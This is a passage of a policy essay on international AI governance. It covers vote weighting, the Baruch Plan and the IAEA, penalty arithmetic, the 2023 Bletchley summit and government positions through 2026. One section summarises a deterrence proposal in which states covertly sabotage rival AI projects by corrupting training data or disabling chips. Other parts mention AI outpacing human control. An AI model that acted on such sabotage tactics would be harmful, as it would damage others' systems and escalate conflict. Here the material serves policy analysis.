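With one vote per state, countries that have no frontier AI could outvote the United States and China, and both might stay out. The survey gives the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, as an example. Its members refused to weight votes by size or wealth, and the United States did not join.

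Reserving seats for the most capable states is a compromise. Under the IAEA's statute, the outgoing board gives seats to the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight regions has no country among the ten, the most advanced country there also gets a seat. The full membership elects another 22. An AI body that copied this would have to agree on what counts as advanced. Counting AI chips would favour countries that host foreign companies' data centres. Frontier models are another possible measure, but there are few outside the United States and China.

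Weighted voting can give one country great influence without letting it act alone. In Intelsat's early years, an important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total, which required some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which could be met without European votes, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not stop it. Forethought's plan would give American allies more power, since any four of them could block the release of the project's model weights. Forethought prefers this arrangement to a UN-led project, which could stall in the Security Council, but concedes that a UN project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China.

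Blake and Payton, whose work the survey cites, studied about 300 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005 and found that those dealing with security were more likely to require unanimity. Governments would probably ask for the same rule in negotiations over an AI inspectorate.

### Two ways around the great powers

Bayer, who teaches at a university in Budapest, wants the European Union to found the new organisation. Bayer argues that the United States has lost trust in multilateral forums and that China's model of government meets ideological resistance, which leaves the EU as the most credible host. To attract countries with different values, the organisation would work only on preventing catastrophes and would not cover privacy, bias or market regulation.

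Under Bayer's proposal, states, companies, researchers and civil society groups would have equal representation. Companies would get seats because they run the technology, and civil society groups would get them to represent the public. States could veto the founding standards but not technical enforcement. An emergency unit could meet within hours. Bayer does not say whether one member government could block the founding standards alone. If it could, the EU would have to keep them very short.

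The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, led by a Geneva non-profit, would have an assembly of states design a global AI organisation, on the model of the 1787 convention that wrote the US Constitution. Once more than 50 countries that together have at least half of the world's population and GDP had joined, they would set a date for the assembly. Votes would at first reflect population and GDP, and the organisers want to avoid the vetoes that they blame for earlier failures.

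The initiative has not published a formula for the votes. If population and GDP counted equally and every country took part, the United States would have about 15% of the votes and China about 17%. The assembly could then adopt a charter that both countries opposed, but the charter would bind only the countries that ratified it. The initiative hopes that a shared AI laboratory, costing at least $15 billion, would attract smaller states, and that growing fear of AI's risks would bring in the superpowers. In 2024 it aimed to recruit 15 to 30 countries by November 2025, which would still have been well short of 50.

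Bayer's organisation would be easier to start, because a few companies and European governments could begin without waiting for half the world. The assembly would have a much better claim to represent the people its rules would affect. Neither design gives the United States or China much reason to accept decisions they dislike.

### The Baruch Plan

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative was inspired by an American proposal of 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had concluded that inspection alone could not prevent an arms race. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the committee wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own all the world's bomb-making material and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still operate ordinary nuclear power stations under licence.

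Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to represent the United States, presented a harsher version at the UN on 14 June. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that ownership would make inspection easier. If only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, any other such plant would be a clear warning, and inspectors would not have to work out what its owner intended.

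Baruch also insisted on punishment, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He thought there would be little time to argue, because although a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, one that seized an authority plant on its territory might need only 12 months.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the opposite. The table compares both plans with the IAEA's statute, adopted ten years later.

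| | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan | IAEA statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would run dangerous plants | The international authority | National governments | National governments |
| What inspectors would check | All nuclear activity | At first unclear; inspection added in November 1946 | The agency's own projects, and whatever else states ask it to check |
| Existing bombs | The US gives them up once controls work | All destroyed within three months | Not covered |
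| Veto over punishment | None | Kept | None within the agency, but the Security Council keeps its own |

The order of the steps was as hard to settle as the veto. Baruch's plan began with a survey of uranium, which would have revealed Soviet resources while the United States gave up very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have taken the information and abandoned the process. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm before any authority existed, knowing that they would refuse. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if, for example, it required China to declare all its chips before American companies stopped their largest training runs.

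On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission adopted the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to *1946*, a report by Kihss (1946) for the New York Herald Tribune, Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make some decisions by majority vote but rejected ending the great powers' veto over punishment. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and it never took effect.

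The veto may have been the wrong issue for Baruch to fight over. Delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. The columnist Walter Lippmann and others pointed out that it would also have achieved little. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote, and if they were unwilling to fight, abolishing the veto would not change their minds.

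A different voting rule would probably not have saved the plan, because neither side was ready to give up the bomb. Stalin had started a crash programme to build one in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows from his cables that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but Gromyko later wrote that he was certain Stalin would have built the bomb anyway. Many American officials wanted to keep their monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, expected it to last another ten to twenty years, but it ended in August 1949.

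One failed negotiation shows that a country with a lead may refuse to share control because it overestimates how long the lead will last, but it doesn't prove that international ownership is impossible.

### The weaker agency that states accepted

The IAEA began work in 1957 on very different terms. Its statute required it to respect "the sovereign rights of States". Countries could ask for materials, equipment and expert help, but had to accept inspection of the projects that received them. The agency could inspect anything else only if the states concerned asked it to. A member could leave after five years.

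Within those limits, the inspectors could go to any relevant place at any time, see all the data and question anyone who handled the material. The statute needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from among the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada, so no single great power could prevent the agency's creation.

States joined the International Atomic Energy Agency because it offered them something and asked little in return, but getting them to join meant leaving the American and Soviet arsenals outside its control. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that targeted enforcement may likewise be more feasible for AI than a powerful monopoly. An AI agency could offer computing power or access to advanced models in exchange for inspections. Most countries would find this appealing, but those closest to superintelligence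 would need the help least.

### Penalties, from publicity to force

Publicity is the mildest penalty. The IAEA's board must report a breach to all members and to the UN, and Bayer's organisation could publish a list of offenders. A company that sells AI to banks and hospitals might work hard to get off such a list, but a government secretly building AI for its armed forces would probably ignore it.

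A body can also take away something the offender needs. The IAEA can suspend its help and ask for its materials back. Bayer proposes enforcing rules through application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which other software reaches a company's AI model. Providers of high-risk models would have to register their APIs, perhaps under a new internet domain, .aiapi. Offenders could lose their registration or the digital keys that give them access.

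These penalties would be faster than most sanctions because no government would have to approve each one. However, Bayer acknowledges that offenders could use unregistered connections or run models privately. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without a connection. Cutting off a country's chip supply would hurt more, but only gradually if the country had a large stockpile.

Broader sanctions, such as restrictions on banks or oil, depend on other governments. Russia's veto in the UN Security Council protected Syria from tougher measures over its chemical weapons, and it could also protect an ally that broke an AI treaty. The treaty's members could avoid the Council by agreeing in advance to impose trade penalties themselves, as Trager and colleagues propose.

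Force is the last resort for enforcing an agency's decisions. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Baruch Plan allowed for a possible atomic attack on a country that broke the rules. An AI agency would likewise have to rely on its members' armed forces or hackers, and those members would risk a war. They might reasonably decide that a minor breach was not worth that risk, so an agency also needs milder penalties that it can credibly use.

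### How large must a penalty be?

The earlier example of two racing states can show when a penalty would work. Each state gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if only it races, 1 if both race, and 0 if only it holds back. Inspectors detect cheating with probability *p*, and the other members then impose a penalty of *F*.

If the rival complies, a state gets 4 − *pF* by cheating and 3 by complying, so complying is better when *pF* is greater than 1. The condition is the same if the rival cheats, since the state then gets 1 − *pF* by cheating and 0 by complying. A large enough penalty can therefore make complying the better choice even for a state that does not trust its rival.

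If inspectors catch a cheating member early enough for the others to stop its project before it succeeds, the cheat gets 3 minus the penalty instead of 4 minus the penalty. The table gives the smallest penalty that would remove the gain from cheating on a rival that complies.

| Chance of detection | Cheat caught too late to stop it | Cheat caught in time | Caught too late, and vetoes block half of all penalties |
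|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 20% | 5 | 4 | 10 |

The payoff for winning the race is 4 higher than the payoff for losing it. At a 20% chance of detection, the penalty for a state caught too late would have to be worse than losing the race to deter cheating. Even with good inspectors, penalties would have to be harsher if governments often failed to impose them. Vetoes that block half of all penalties weaken deterrence as much as halving the chance of detection.

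These values are only illustrative. A leader who expected superintelligence to bring permanent dominance might value winning at 10, which would raise the necessary penalty from 1.1 to 7.8 even with a 90% chance of detection. Trade sanctions might not deter that leader, but stopping the project early still could.

### Deterrence without an agency

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage, which they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", could restrain rival states without an international agency. They dismiss a voluntary halt because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of secret work. They expect some states to break any treaty that is not backed by the threat of force.

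The threats would increase in severity. A state might begin by spying on a developer, then covertly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail. It could then move to overt cyberattacks on data centres and power stations, and finally to missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that building underground would protect a developer, because construction might take three to five times as long as usual and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened.

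Deterrence requires no voting. Any state capable of sabotage can in effect veto its rivals' largest projects, while countries without that ability have no say. Deterrence would still require some of an agency's work. Rivals would have to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that only answers customers' questions, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site complied. They also want governments to explain in advance how they would respond to each kind of threat, and to keep large data centres away from cities.

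Their advice on sabotage is hard to reconcile with this openness. They favour cyberattacks partly because the damage can look like an ordinary fault in a training run. But a government that doesn't realise it was attacked has no reason to feel deterred. It may also take an ordinary fault for an attack and retaliate against a rival that did nothing.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but expects it to slow AI, not halt it permanently. It also warns of military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, missile strikes would be the only threat left to rivals, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. An agency could make such attacks less likely by showing which projects were harmless, but only if the states making the threats trusted its inspectors.

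### What would restrain the agency itself?

A body strong enough to stop any country from building superintelligence would be worth capturing. A government that controlled an inspectorate could use it to steal secrets and overlook its own breaches. If it captured a joint laboratory, the government might gain superintelligence itself.

The American planners of 1946 saw a similar danger in an authority that owned the world's bomb-making plants. They wanted to spread the plants among countries so that no state would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory. Forethought's project would have half of its data centres in the United States, so it would have to rely on its shutdown switches and split weights instead.

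The IAEA's statute forbids staff to take instructions from governments and requires inspectors to check the agency's own operations. An AI body could adopt both rules, though neither would stop a government from pressuring officials in private.

Bayer worries about powerful companies as well as powerful states. Large developers could use their seats to press for rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Bayer would rotate seats, open nominations for working groups, publish audits and decisions, and let members appeal. These checks would make it easier to notice if a company or state had captured the body. They could also slow down a body that is supposed to respond to emergencies within hours, so it would make sense to hear appeals against emergency orders after the orders had taken effect.

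Forethought would also make its first treaty temporary. Members would have to agree on a permanent arrangement within five years of the project building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The deadline would give them a chance to correct a bad design, but they would have to renegotiate with whichever government had gained the most power from AGI by then.

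## Why did the UK turn down a global AI agency in 2023?

Strictly speaking, the UK did not turn down a global AI agency in 2023. The statements remembered as a refusal were about the aims of one event, the AI Safety Summit that November. In June, newspapers reported that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, was considering a global AI watchdog for London. By October, one of the two people preparing his summit was telling the public not to expect a new institution.

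### From a London watchdog to five modest aims

On 29 March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper, a formal statement of policy, on regulating AI at home. It proposed no single AI regulator, as The Star reported in *Britain opts for 'adaptable' AI rules, with no single regulator* (2023). Existing regulators, such as those for medicines, competition and data protection, would deal with AI in their own fields. Ministers argued that a heavy-handed and rigid approach would slow the adoption of AI, according to The Next Web (2023). The white paper did not settle whether the UK would support a global agency, because a country can do without an AI regulator at home and still support an international one.

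According to the June reports, Sunak was considering two bodies, a watchdog like the IAEA and a research centre like CERN. That month he announced in Washington that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety. A few days later he told London Tech Week that he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation", according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Unlocking innovation* (2024). He might have meant an international agency with its headquarters in London, or a British institute that other countries consulted, which is closer to what he got.

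Rishi Sunak's own technology secretary was arguing for a different approach. Chloe Smith, who was covering Michelle Donelan's maternity leave, told a forum in Paris that the government must avoid "traditional governance models" and work with businesses to regulate technologies like AI, according to UKTN's *Tech secretary says ‘traditional models’ not enough to regulate AI* (2023). Traditional models would include an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was founded by treaty in the 1950s.

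The official plan no longer included an agency by 19 September, when the government gave Parliament its five aims for the summit (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Ministers wanted a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, a process for international collaboration, safety measures for companies to adopt, joint research on testing and standards, and a demonstration of what safe AI could do for the world. The second aim included supporting "national and international frameworks", a phrase broad enough to cover many arrangements, but none of the five aims was to create a new institution.

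Donelan, by then back at work, raised expectations again six days later. LBC's *Tech Secretary hoping for agreement over AI safety ‘smoke alarm’ at summit* (2023) reported that she hoped the summit would end with a treaty, but the phrase it quotes from her, "agreement across nations", is weaker. She used "smoke alarm" to describe a way of warning about AI risks. Even a treaty would not necessarily create an agency, so her remarks are poor evidence that the London watchdog was still under consideration.

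### What Matt Clifford ruled out

In early October, *The Guardian* saw a draft agenda for the summit that mentioned an "AI Safety Institute", which would let national security agencies examine frontier models. The institute looked like it might be an international body. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, responded on X on 3 October, according to Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*.

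According to the law firm Freshfields, Clifford said the summit's immediate aims did not include setting up a single new international institution. The word "immediate" limits the statement to the summit and the period around it, and "single" leaves open the possibility of several bodies or a network of national ones. *Computing*'s paraphrase omits both words, which makes the statement sound much more final.

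In *Collaboration is Key to UK Gov’s AI Safety Summit*, Greenberg quotes the reason Clifford gave in the same exchange. The government's view was that "most countries will want to develop their own capabilities in this space", particularly for evaluating frontier models. Clifford added that collaboration with other countries, academics and civil society was key to managing the risks.

A headline from the same autumn, "We don't want to set up global AI regulator, says UK tech secretary", seems to go further, but Sumability's *UK Seeks International Cooperation, Not Regulation, at Upcoming AI Summit*, a short digest of the story, limits Donelan's position to the upcoming summit and quotes none of her words. It also reports that the government hoped to build international networks and frameworks, perhaps through a series of summits. On that evidence, the technology secretary's statement differs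 from Clifford's mainly in scope, because hers was about a regulator while his also covered bodies with no power to regulate, such as a permanent scientific panel like the IPCC.

By late October, outsiders expected the UK's AI summit to produce few rules. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) predicted that the summit would not create a new international regulatory framework, but thought it would be worthwhile if governments left with a shared understanding of the main risks.

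### What Britain got at Bletchley

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Six days later, Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior civil servant, explained its four main results to MPs. The table follows their account in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

| Result | Who took part | What it committed them to |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the US and China | A shared statement about the risks of frontier AI, with no legal obligations |
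| Scientific report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio | Experts nominated by the same 28 countries | A summary of the evidence before the next summit, without recommendations |
| Testing before release | Nine AI companies, the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia | Voluntary access for government testers looking for extreme national security risks |
| AI Safety Institute | The UK | £100 million over two financial years, and the same level of funding until 2030 |

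Clifford considered the testing agreement a landmark. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before its release, mostly with its own staff. He expected competitors to make the company much less patient with its next model. He also thought that no private company knew enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them properly, because governments hold much of that knowledge.

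The testers would examine each model in the form the public would receive. They would need only ordinary access to test a chatbot, but a company that planned to publish a model's weights would have to hand over the full model. Seven of the nine companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The organisers added the French company Mistral, because it publishes its models, and Elon Musk's AI company. Clifford said all nine could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

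The new institute grew out of a government taskforce under Ian Hogarth, who had imagined the international "Island" laboratory earlier that year. He now led a much smaller, national body. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, ministers nevertheless called the institute a "global hub based in the UK". This gave Sunak the geographical home he had wanted, though for testing rather than regulation. The UK government's *Safety testing chair's statement of session outcomes* (2023) adds that the institute would help other countries develop their own testing capability, as Clifford had described in October.

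Some participants at Bletchley wanted stronger international arrangements. South Korea called for a new AI organisation under the United Nations. It also agreed to host the next summit, so it evidently thought a UN body was compatible with the British series of meetings. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher, said that national institutes were "not enough" and asked for an international network, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. The same article quotes Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who thought the declaration would have no real effect on AI regulation. She said the EU's draft AI Act, a new American executive order and a G7 code of conduct all had more substance.

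Clifford would have accepted some of this. He told the MPs that in the summer his team would probably have been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda.

### The reasons officials gave

The only reason given with the statement about institutions was that countries would want their own capability. Mian told the committee that Britain wanted its own because companies should not be "marking their own homework", and because the science of testing was so new that public money could do a lot for it. These are good arguments for a public tester, but they would apply just as well to an international one.

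An MP asked Clifford whether a report that needed the agreement of 28 countries would be out of date by the time it came out. Clifford replied that Britain was fully engaged with the UN's new advisory body on AI but had worried about relying on it for the next summit, since "these things traditionally take a long time". He was explaining why Bengio had the job of writing the report. His answer shows how the organisers saw the UN, but he did not offer it as a reason for turning down an agency.

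Sunak's remarks about China bear more directly on a global agency. He had insisted on inviting the Chinese government to the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and The San Juan Daily Star quotes him as saying that no strategy for AI could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. China attended the broad sessions and signed the declaration, but it was not invited to the session on testing, which the organisers had always meant for countries with similar values and a long history of security cooperation.

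Clifford denied that this reflected any disagreement. He said Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad and Western ones did not serve customers in China, so each side could test its own companies. Because the two sides did not cooperate on security, he thought it "unlikely that they would ever come under the same testing regime", although their standards might become similar.

The strongest of the official reasons is that some safety tests depend on knowledge that governments do not share with rivals. Testing whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, requires people who know how such weapons work. An agency that tested both American and Chinese models would run into this problem immediately. However, secrecy explains only why Britain did not propose a *global* tester. The countries in the closed session could have set up a joint agency of their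 own, but they chose a voluntary arrangement between governments and companies.

Ministers also said there was no time to legislate. When MPs asked Donelan in the weeks after Bletchley why the government had no AI bill, she answered that a law would have taken about a year and "we don't have a year to wait", since the next models were due within six months, according to LBC's *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary*. TelecomTV's *UK’s AI ambitions look a tad artificial* reports that Sunak had already asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Both were talking about domestic legislation, but their arguments count even more against a treaty, which takes longer to write than an act of Parliament and is harder to amend.

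### What outsiders suspected

Analysts suggested reasons that ministers did not mention, including American reluctance. This is plausible because the US announced its own safety institute shortly before the summit, and an agency without American support would have had few frontier companies to inspect. Clifford called the US the key player among Western countries and was in daily contact with the White House by the end. Yet he described the American attitude as a "full-throated endorsement" of British leadership, and nothing he told the committee suggests that the US had vetoed an agency. The British may have anticipated American opposition, in which case no veto would have been needed.

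Freshfields thought that all countries, Britain included, would be cautious about global action that might deprive them of a national advantage. Britain had one to protect. Google DeepMind is based in London, Clifford ranked the country's AI start-ups third, behind those of the US and China, and Donelan had written in the white paper that she wanted Britain to become an "AI superpower".

The wish to attract industry explains Britain's domestic policy better than it explains why the country turned down a global agency. Clifford praised the white paper for leaving small companies alone, and thought that anyone "building something unusually powerful" should face unusual scrutiny. OpenAI's founders had wanted a similar threshold for their international authority. Such a body would not have troubled small start-ups, but it might have troubled the few large laboratories that Britain hoped would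 expand in London and whose cooperation the new institute needed.

A more critical view is that the government was simply averse to regulation. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, an academic study, defends the use of existing regulators in principle but argues that ministers were increasingly promoting innovation by weakening checks. It warns that Britain could become a "reluctant follower" of decisions made elsewhere, especially in the EU.

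The MPs who questioned Mian had a similar worry. Their chair, Greg Clark, found it remarkable that no regulator's powers needed even a small adjustment for AI, and noted that Parliament would now be unable to legislate before 2025. Mian answered that the government had seen no evidence of gaps and would keep the matter under review.

### How the reasons have held up

Clifford's forecast about national capabilities came partly true within months. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to form an international network of publicly backed safety institutes, according to LBC's *AI safety summits could help shape UK legislation, Technology Secretary says* (2024). Even counting every EU member, that is fewer than a fifth of the world's states. Britain was spending about £50 million a year on its institute, more than many governments could afford. Clifford told MPs that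 the division between countries that make AI and countries that only use it had come up repeatedly at Bletchley. Countries that only use AI might be able to afford testing only through a shared agency.

Nor do national bodies make an international one unnecessary. Countries with nuclear power stations have their own regulators and accept IAEA inspectors as well.

His doubts about the UN's speed look justified. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in July 2026, 32 months after the Bletchley summit, whereas Bengio's group had an interim report ready for the Seoul summit in May 2024.

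The argument about China has weakened in one respect. In 2023 Clifford said that the two countries' AI companies were "in two separate universes", but Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have since published the weights of powerful models, which anyone in Britain can download. If a Chinese laboratory tests a model badly before publishing it, the consequences are no longer confined to China. Britain therefore has a better reason to want common tests than it had in 2023. The obstacle Clifford identified, the lack of security cooperation, remains.

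Donelan's argument has weakened the most since 2023. She was right that a voluntary agreement was quicker than a law, and it gave the institute access to models in the meantime. But the wait for a law has now lasted more than three years. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI laws inevitable but not right for today, says UK government*, the Conservative government accepted in a later policy paper that every country would eventually need AI legislation, and said that it would make sense once understanding of the risks "has matured".

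That condition may never be met in time. In a letter published on 30 November 2026, the institute told the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). If AI advances faster than people's understanding of it, a government that waits to understand it will legislate too late.

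The Labour party won the 2024 election after promising rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but it too has yet to introduce them. In January 2025 its AI minister, Feryal Clark, wanted Britain to do its "own thing" on regulation, according to NBC Bay Area's *The UK wants to do its ‘own thing’ on AI regulation*. A month later Britain and the US declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley. Sixty-one other countries, including China, did sign, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*.

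Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement is weak evidence of its attitude to an agency. A leaked draft had no firm commitments and barely mentioned the aims of Bletchley, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. The minister for AI gave better evidence of the government's thinking a little over two years after Bletchley, when he said that the renamed AI Security Institute needed no statutory powers. He thought the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong, according to MLex. Donelan had defended the absence of a law by saying that legislation took a year.

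### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has been more ambitious abroad. In September he told reporters that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a global agreement because of its relations with the EU, the US and China and the institute's expertise (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He said warnings from people who knew the technology had made him think again, but that he did not want to become a "doom-monger".

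By 30 November he sounded more alarmed. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham warns that AI may soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
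- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

In his announcement, Burnham neither proposes a new international body nor rules one out. The third guardrail would most obviously need one. For now he is offering Britain's own institute, which will publish draft international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, share its expertise with other governments and help companies with independent evaluations. This is a larger version of the "global hub" of 2023, with the advantage that the institute already exists. Other governments might reasonably ask why a British agency should judge whether a model is safe for them, particularly if Britain is hoping for investment from the company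 that made it.

Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law, for which there is no timetable. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that agreement is due at the G20 summit in November 2027, and that Burnham accepts governments may have to start applying safeguards before then. Donelan also put international agreement ahead of legislation, because it was faster. Burnham has kept her order of priorities even though the agreement is now a year away. In September a parliamentary committee on human rights asked for comprehensive AI legislation. The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators, much as the white paper had in March 2023.

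The support of the US and China mattered most in 2023 and still does. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks that Britain can lead on guardrails against the loss of control but needs the support of both countries. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, points out that Burnham used his first UN speech to announce an AI defence partnership with the US while promoting global rules that President Trump rejects. Closer defence ties with the US may make it harder for Britain to act as an honest broker with China.

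The British government also faces internal disagreements and a tight schedule, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises a Politico analysis. Burnham admitted that he had at first needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister. When he said that the issue had become unthinkably more serious in his four months in office, some of his more technically minded colleagues were scornful in their WhatsApp groups.

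Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, who brought governments together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Brown's London summit turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators but cannot legally bind them. Burnham could follow that precedent without a treaty, and Clifford's 2023 statement would not prevent him from doing so. But Brown's partners already had financial regulators that could demand a bank's records, while the AI Security Institute has no such power over AI companies.

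## Which other governments want or reject a global regulator, and why?

Burnham needs the support of governments that disagree about whether a global regulator should exist. The United States rejects one outright. At least 20 other governments want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and help check compliance. China has founded an international AI organisation, but nothing announced so far would give that organisation the power to regulate.

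### The United States

At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance said "I am not here to talk about AI safety" and attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation. RUSI cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted that the closing statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the UN. The United States still refused to sign. Many observers thought this was partly because of the wording on diversity and inclusion, so the refusal is weak evidence of the US attitude to a global regulator. If The Times was right, the demand to leave out the UN is better evidence of that attitude.

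A year later, at the summit in New Delhi, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and objected to "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to Common Dreams. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) proposes "real AI sovereignty" instead, with American technology for allies.

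This follows the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan promotes exports of American chips, models, software and standards to friendly countries and aims to deny advanced computing to adversaries, above all China, according to Opinio Juris' *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025). It also aims to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. So the administration wants other countries to share common standards, as long as they are American and spread through trade.

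Trump repeated the refusal at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, saying the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). He promised that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely instead (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

Trump objects to giving other countries a share of power over AI companies, not to government power over them as such. After Amodei called for a slower pace of development that month, Trump posted that his administration already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The administration had previously labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and held up the release of one of the company's models, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

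### The White House accord

A week after the speech, Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and a team that checks those controls. An outside auditor should then assess them, and an independent committee of the board should make sure the company fixes any problems.

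The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies set deadlines for four of its goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies have until 31 December to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Sputnik, *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027*, 2026), and the board reviews are also due in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). A company could therefore hire its auditor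 a month before there are agreed standards for the auditor to check.

The terms Mascellino reports give no role to foreign governments or international bodies. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, and they and Trump accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, presumably American law. Other countries would benefit only indirectly, by using many of the same models.

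### The September call for an international institution

On 21 September, the day before Trump's speech, Norway and Finland led a group of governments that asked for much more. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the Finnish president's website, at first had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eleven of the countries were European, and the others included Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. A Dutch version published the next day counted 21 countries.

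The signatories want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. These requests overlap with the White House accord, which also provides for outside assessment. The main difference is that the 20 governments want testing to be mandatory.

They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passed certain levels of capability. Asking members only to "explore" the idea commits the signatories to very little. The body would combine a standard-setter with at least part of an inspectorate, but it would not be a full regulator, because the signatories do not ask for any power to punish a company or halt a training run.

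The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The institution would therefore begin without the United States and China, which build most frontier models.

At the General Assembly, the speeches were mostly about control. Finnish president Alexander Stubb said countries could compete, cooperate or slow down, and that he preferred to cooperate. Emmanuel Macron wanted quick action to protect children, and Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva called for regulation of AI and large technology companies. Guterres came closest to asking for restraint when he called for conditions that would allow "responsible pacing".

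Guterres was more specific on 24 November. He wanted governments to agree on minimum requirements for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate the risks, and to work towards a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) gives his timetable in its title. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will be in office for most of that year.

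### The candidate who compared AI with nuclear weapons

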